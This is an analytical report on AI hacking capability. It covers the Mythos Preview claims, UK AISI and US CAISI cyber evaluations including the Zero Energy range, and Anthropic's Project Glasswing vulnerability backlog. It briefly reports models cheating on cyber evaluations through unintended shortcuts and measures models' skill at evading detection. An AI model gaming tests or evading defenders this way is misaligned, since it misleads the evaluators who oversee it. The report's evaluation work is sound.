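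False alarms are a large part of why finding a flaw is harder than recognising one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain serious flaws. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the others produces about 500 false alarms, and someone has to check each one. The rate that Fort's models showed on the repaired code would produce more than 6,600, though that is probably too pessimistic, since repaired code looks unusually like flawed code. Someone who hands the model the right function has already done most of this sorting. Asking about a single function also hints that it is flawed, because people rarely do so unless they suspect it.

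In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the selection mattered. Its researchers gave five models the entire file that contained each flaw and let each model try eight times. No model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts, and Opus 4.6 named it in seven, but only after naming something else. When given just the function, Opus and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time.

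*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post, concluded from Semgrep's results that AISLE's experiment should not change anyone's view of Mythos. That goes a little too far, because Semgrep did not test Mythos, and eight attempts are far fewer than the roughly one thousand runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD. An older model that found the flaw once in 500 attempts would almost certainly have failed Semgrep's test, but it might have succeeded if given as many runs as Anthropic made.

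AISLE also answered the complaint about selected code. Its *System Over Model* reported that small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning a codebase without hand-picked extracts. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar tried to reproduce this with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that less clear. AISLE's system also found new flaws in FreeBSD, which the project's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence for AISLE's argument because nobody knew in advance where they were.

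### From "reckoning" to "hype"

Most of the early coverage was alarmed. The New York Times's *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity ‘Reckoning’* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* followed. Albergotti's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (2026) reported that the model had frightened some business leaders from outside technology at a conference in Washington a week later. Some coverage also got details wrong. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* described the 27-year-old bug as a 27-year-old operating system.

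Doubts appeared in the first week too. On 10 April, Wired's *Anthropic’s Mythos Will Force a Cybersecurity Reckoning* (2026) asked whether the announcement was more hype or "a true turning point", and quoted the argument that existing AI agents already made hacking easier and cheaper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the same possibility that day. If older models could already do much of what Mythos could, Mythos was less of a breakthrough, and keeping it off the market protected people less than Anthropic implied.

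Specialists still disagreed about the model in May, according to The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained of "very bold claims that we can't assess" because so few organisations had access. Anthony Grieco, the security chief at Cisco, did have access and considered the model significantly more powerful than existing systems in some areas. Neither man was a neutral judge, since Gurvich runs a security business and Cisco was a partner in Anthropic's programme.

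By 20 May a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), judged that the early fears looked exaggerated. By then officials in several countries had met banks about the risk, and the White House was considering rules for new models. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers' reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on real attacks. One researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years"; the difficulty was in checking and fixing them.

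### Which claims held up

Later tests supported the claim about exploits more strongly than Anthropic's other claims. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new benchmarks from projects led by university researchers. ExploitBench contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos achieved full code execution on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any of them with the same tools. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos successfully exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

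ExploitBench partly addresses Marcus's objection, because V8's sandbox was switched on. But an attacker would still have had to break out of the browser tab, and the main ExploitGym results came from software with its defences turned off. Anthropic ran its own models in both cases, though ExploitBench's designers checked the records. Both benchmarks give the model information about the flaw, so they don't measure how well it finds new ones.

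In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an older version of Mythos and partly because the tests were too easy to separate them. The UK's AI Security Institute also called Mythos "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

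It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that in May the number was 262% above its 2025 level. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), for example, Mozilla called the number of Firefox flaws it had fixed with Mythos and other models "unprecedented". But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on using them.

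Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, suggest the same conclusion. After its developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this part of the work may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That would be less dramatic than what Anthropic announced, but it would save the people who check the reports a great deal of time.

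In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within six to 12 months. Anthropic began selling one less than three weeks later, on 9 June, when it released two configurations of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, went only to approved users. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that pass suspicious requests about cybersecurity to a weaker Claude model. A US government order interrupted access to both later that month, but sales of Fable 5 resumed in July. From then on, whether ordinary customers could use the abilities Anthropic had withheld in April depended mainly on how well those filters worked.

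## How the UK and US governments test models' hacking ability

Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, but the British government had access to the model and ran its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Neither body sells AI models, so their results are a useful check on the companies that do. But both measure only capability, the first step toward harm, and their scores depend heavily on how much help, time and computing power they give a model.

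### Questions and puzzles

The easiest test to run is a quiz. Testers put several hundred questions to a model, and a program marks the answers. AISI used this method for months in its early work. A quiz can show that a model knows how attacks work, but not that it can carry one out.

A *capture-the-flag task* is a contained security puzzle. The model gets a target with a weakness, some tools and an instruction to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Success is easy to judge because the model either produces the right string or doesn't.

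AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical person who could solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
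| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model normally gets five attempts at each task. It may use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or up to 50 million in some tests of the harder levels. Reading files, reasoning and issuing commands all use tokens, so the limit roughly caps how much work the model can do.

No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time with the larger budget.

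### Time horizons

A score of 73% means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, so AISI also estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Researchers often use a success rate of 50%, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on 80%. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

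The usual way to find a horizon is to fit an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes half of all four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore four hours or one hour, depending on whether it is reported at a 50% or 80% success rate.

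A separate, exponential curve describes how the horizons of the best models have grown. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software tests of METR, a research non-profit.

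Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so much better than either trend predicted that the method largely stopped working. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. If a model never fails, AISI cannot estimate how hard a task must be to defeat it, so the estimates for these two models have no reliable upper bound. In May, AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

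The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

### Cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag puzzles leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's methods, criticises them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI moved to *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which a model can try an attack of many steps without harming anyone.

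In its published tests, AISI has most often used a range called The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. It works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most models get ten attempts. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completed and how many attempts reached the end.

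Models were improving quickly even before Mythos Preview. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that no public model had yet completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed it in April.

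| Model | Range | Average steps | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | – | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | – | None |
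| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. Two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, so these results alone do not show that the later Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. The rise from no full runs to several is more convincing evidence of progress, as is the later version's success on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. The first version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

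### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had beaten its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that has stronger security than The Last Ones and whose designers did not deliberately leave any route open. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. Their only objective was to take control of the Windows systems in the research division.

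GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would get a perfect score less than one time in 20.

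The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. It is much closer to research than to trying a list of known attacks.

However, the test was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so in effect they began with a foothold inside the company. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a well-built network than of their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

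The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that five hours was the single fastest run. Some coverage had wrongly reported that the model did in five hours what took people five months. The NCSC treated the result as urgent, as the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) shows.

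### Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

A company's safeguards matter less if an open-weight model has the same abilities. On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July.

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models finished it in six and seven. The gap was wider on ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 made partial progress but never achieved full code execution, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

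In a separate study of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. The joint assessment did not express the gap in months. For each open-weight model, AISI found an older closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the capture-the-flag tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

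The same method gives a rough figure for Kimi K3. Its 17 steps are close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months earlier. That five-month gap is within AISI's range, but the comparison is based on a single simulated network.

The lag also depends on which ability is tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

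CAISI also rates models' hacking ability on a common scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1) with 400 more points. Kimi K3's rating is uncertain because CAISI calculated it from ExploitBench alone.

For a criminal, the gap may be smaller than these tests suggest. The testers had turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, they did not compare Kimi K3 with the US models as companies normally offer them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI also estimated that a full-length attempt on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford more attempts than with Opus 4.6, at $85.

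### What ten attempts are worth

One success in ten, as with Kimi K3, suggests a chance of about 10% per attempt, though so small a sample is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. Taking 10% as the true figure, an attacker who tries ten times has a good chance of getting in. All ten attempts fail with a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of at least one success is:

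1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

This assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time and may keep getting stuck at the same point in a network. In an extreme case, a model could always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine. Its average success rate would still be 10%, but trying any one company ten times would be no better than trying it once.

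Failures can also alert the defenders. If they have a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt and shutting the attacker out for good, the chance of success within ten tries drops from 65% to about 34%. An attacker who will accept any victim can partly avoid this by trying ten different companies once each. Repeated attempts are therefore more worrying for small businesses in general than for one particular bank.

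### Why the scores can be too high or too low

In The Last Ones, nobody was watching for the attacker, and setting off alerts did not count against the model. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems investigated what that protection detected. AISI's results therefore cannot show whether a model would succeed before a security team stopped it.

In March 2026, before Mythos, the NCSC noted that the attacks of then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models have since become much better at breaking in, but they may not have become much quieter. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at 52% of tasks that test whether it can evade detection, against 51% for Sol. The small gain in evasion is some comfort,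 but only to organisations that monitor their networks.

The targets are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. This could bias the result in either direction, because a messy network has more ways in but is harder to navigate.

Another problem with public benchmarks is that later models may have seen the answers in training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The drop is large enough to make the perfect score doubtful as a measure of skill, although the newer flaws may have been harder. Cheating can also distort results, because a model that completes a task by an unintended shortcut can get credit for an ability it lacks. In July, AISI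 reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Other testing choices lower scores. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make, through tools, prompts and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability, and AISI often keeps it modest so that results stay comparable. With the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest capture-the-flag tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Mythos Preview was still completing further steps of The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, which attackers can download and adapt for as long as they like.

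The range tests also measure a model working alone. A skilled person who steps in when the model gets stuck might achieve far more, but AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for what the models can do on such a network, but real companies could face less risk than the result suggests, because the lack of defenders in the test could matter more than the lack of human help. AISI also kept the models off the internet during the test, a sensible precaution given that one of its tests in July had reached a real software project.

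### From a score to a risk threshold

AI companies have set thresholds at which a model's hacking ability calls for stronger precautions. Under one of OpenAI's two criteria, a model is at the top level, "Critical", if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI initially said it could not rule this out for Astra. By November it had classified both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that decision.

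There is no agreed standard for how strong a target's defences must be to count as "hardened", so two findings about GPT-6 Astra that seem to conflict can both be true. The model beat Zero Energy, a test target that AISI had built with many standard defences, in every run that finished. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

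Other companies' thresholds, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, are also hard to compare. Amazon's concerns whether a moderately skilled person could use a model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The criteria used by Magic, a smaller developer, include a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. They propose calculating the risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain quantities influence each other and each quantity has a table of probabilities.

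In a simple invented example, a government wants to know how much damage attackers could do by using a new model against mid-sized companies. The network contains four quantities: whether the model can break into such companies on its own, whether it passes a cyber range test, whether a company monitors its systems, and whether an attempted break-in succeeds. The model's true ability affects both the test result and whether the attempt succeeds, while monitoring affects only whether the attempt succeeds.

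| Input | Invented value | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the ability, before the test | 30% | Expert judgement |
| Chance that a model with the ability passes | 90% | Repeated tests and expert judgement |
| Chance that a model without it passes anyway | 20% | Expert judgement of how realistic the range is |
| Companies that monitor their systems | 40% | Surveys |
| Success per attempt for a model with the ability | 30% without monitoring, 5% with it | Mostly expert judgement |
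| Success per attempt for a model without it | 2% without monitoring, 0% with it | Mostly expert judgement |

Suppose the model passes. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it has the ability:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

An attempt succeeds 20% of the time if the model has the ability and 1.2% of the time if it doesn't, averaged over companies with and without monitoring. Weighting these rates by the 66% chance that the model has the ability and the 34% chance that it doesn't gives an overall success rate of about 13.6% per attempt, up from 6.8% before the test. With 1,000 attempts a year and $200,000 of damage per success, the estimate of yearly damage rises from about $14 million to $27 million. If the government had set its threshold at $20 million, the estimate would now exceed it.

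The accuracy of the estimate depends on the experts' guesses. If they thought the range so easy that a model without the ability would pass 60% of the time, the same test result would give a 39% chance that the model has the ability and yearly damage of about $17 million, which would put the model under the threshold. The number of attempts and the damage per success are also guesses, and they are among the factors SaferAI's experts disagreed on most.

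A Bayesian network makes these disagreements visible without removing them, and testers can replace some of the guesses with measurements. In this example, the most useful experiment might be to run a range like Zero Energy with a security team on duty, because the 5% success rate against monitored companies is a guess that AISI has not tested in its published ranges.

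## Project Glasswing: using the same ability to repair software

A model that can break into a test network can also help a software company find weaknesses in its own code. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview, to give the makers of important software that help before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic and its partners soon found thousands of flaws, but repairs were much slower. The published counts are easy to misread.

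### Who got access

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic provided free credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, so the programme could also win Anthropic customers.

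On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the broader Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

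### From a model's report to an installed patch

Glasswing consists of two efforts. Partners scan their own software and keep most of the results private. Anthropic scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and publishes running totals.

In the open-source effort, Claude produces a *candidate*, meaning any crash or suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges whether it is real and how severe, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked candidates, which Anthropic sends them directly. The maintainers decide whether the flaw is one their software is supposed to withstand, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Users still have to install the patch, and Anthropic's counts don't cover installation.

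Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw's details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The policy allows extensions and exceptions. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) identified ten unpublished findings that were past the 90 days.

### The Firefox repairs

Firefox is the best-documented success. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

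These numbers are better evidence than a count of a model's discoveries, because Mozilla's engineers judged each report and changed the code. To let outsiders judge the reports' quality, Mozilla also published 12 of them earlier than it normally would, including one about a 20-year-old flaw.

An attacker would usually have to combine several of the 271 flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence and take over someone's computer. Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating when it causes certain recognisable kinds of crash, and generally does not build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it.

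In its first progress report, on 22 May, Anthropic noted that Mozilla had found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February, Mozilla had also built its own system for directing the models. The system assigns a model to one part of the code and requires it to confirm each suspected flaw with a test that anyone can rerun. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system, so the tenfold rise cannot be attributed to Mythos alone.

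### Ten thousand flaws, and how many were fixed

The programme's most quoted number comes from the same progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired or who had judged their severity, and outsiders have no list of the flaws to check.

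The open-source figures are much more detailed. The table compares the May totals with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (Help Net Security, 2026) recorded the May totals.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
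|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger to calculate that, about five months into the programme, 9.8% of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8%, or 202, had been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, which would be 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. By November, the dashboard's figures came to 13% reported and 1.7% patched.

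These percentages cover only the open-source candidates, not the partners' 10,000 flaws, many of which may have had private fixes. They are also low partly because they count every candidate. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed most of the candidates, so an unknown number were not flaws. Of the reports that maintainers had received by November, 12% had led to a patch that Anthropic knew of. That is still low, but some reports were only days old, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

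People mixed up the counts almost at once. A commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) summed up the results as "23,019 whispers, 75 patches", but the 23,019 included candidate flaws of every severity, while the 75 patches were only for severe ones. Help Net Security gave 281 as the number of projects scanned, but Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000, and 281 was the number that had received reports.

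The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed up to November. Echo, a software supply chain company, pointed out in Help Net Security that these findings were probably not a random sample, so the confirmation rate may be lower for the rest. The 94% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers will never fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's report totals fell between October and November because many reports had described the same flaws as others.

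Garrity doubted the confirmation rate because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The doubt is reasonable, but the count is not strong evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description or learns that the flaw was already known.

His comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical. The maintainers rated 51.3% that way, which is lower than the roughly 60% that circulated in September. In one case that Help Net Security describes, Mythos gave a flaw in Temporal, a program for coordinating tasks, the highest rating because one customer could interfere with another's work. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password. A model that reads only the source code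 may lack information about how people run the software or who holds which passwords.

### When a backlog is dangerous

Suppose a programme finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 100. The number left open after *t* months is:

(1,000 − 100) × *t*

In this example, 5,400 flaws are open after six months. If the search then stopped, maintainers fixing 100 a month would need another 54 months to clear them. That rate is close to the real one. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's total of patched flaws rose by 532, or about 100 a month, while its total of candidate flaws rose by about 2,800 a month.

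A large backlog can be manageable if the maintainers fix the right flaws first. If only 100 of each month's 1,000 flaws are serious and the team repairs exactly those 100, no serious flaws accumulate. But if the model labels 900 of the 1,000 as serious, including all 100 that really are, and the team picks 100 of those 900 at random, it will spend most of its scarce time on less serious flaws. It will repair only about 11 of the truly serious ones each month, leaving about 533 open after six months.

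An unfixed flaw that nobody else knows about does no damage by itself. Many flaws will never do any damage, because the faulty code never handles anything an outsider can send or because the worst outcome is that a program closes safely. A flaw matters more if many people use the software, an attacker can reach it over the internet, and someone else is likely to find it.

That last condition depends on AI. If attackers had a 0.1% chance each month of finding any given flaw in the backlog of 5,400, they would find about five a month, and at 2% they would find 108. Nobody has measured the real rate, but it should rise as models improve and more people get access to them. Garrity found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so secrecy does not keep other people from reaching the same code. A list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, and the leak that revealed Mythos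 in March shows that Anthropic's files are not always safe.

Releasing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and systems like exploit_agent can automatically turn the patch into an attack on anyone who has not yet installed it. Releasing patches faster therefore helps only if users also install them faster. In May, Anthropic advised companies to shorten the time they spend testing and installing updates.

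### From bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers had been complaining about AI long before Glasswing, mostly because of reports that looked convincing but were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He closed the programme that paid people for finding flaws, then accepted reports again a month later without the cash rewards. A false report that anyone could produce in a minute might take a volunteer hours to disprove.

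The reports then became much better, a change that Mozilla said took only a few months. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

A report of a real flaw takes maintainers more work than a false one, because they have to fix the flaw. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw.

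Anthropic was also short of reviewers, and on 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that sign up. It sends the model's reports straight to the maintainers, without a reviewer checking them first. Google's older OSS-Fuzz is similar, but it tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that Anthropic is handing maintainers the job of sorting real flaws from false ones. He argues that this solves Anthropic's problem, but the maintainers' problem is solved only if they have time for the sorting.

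The objection is fair, but the service is unlikely to do much harm because it is voluntary and, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. That design also makes it least suited to the projects with the fewest people, which may need help most. Maintainers were also already receiving unchecked reports. Of the 5,087 reports they had received by November, 3,225 had come directly from Anthropic without outside review.

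### Can AI write the patches?

The obvious answer to a shortage of people who repair software is to have AI do the repairs, and there was evidence before Mythos that it could. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

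AI can draft a patch in minutes, but that doesn't speed up a maintainer's decision about whether to accept it. Passing automatic tests can be enough in a contest, but a maintainer also has to consider whether the patch will slow the program down, break other software that depends on it or make the code harder to maintain, and may have to deal with the consequences for years.

Companies that repair their own code move faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, but the customers could approve changes to their own software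 without waiting for a volunteer.

Anthropic later directed more of its spending at repair. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, including with automated patching. According to TNW (2026), a person must still approve every patch in the scanning service that Anthropic announced at the same time. This is sensible for code that millions of people may run, but it means human review still limits how quickly software can be repaired.

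### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

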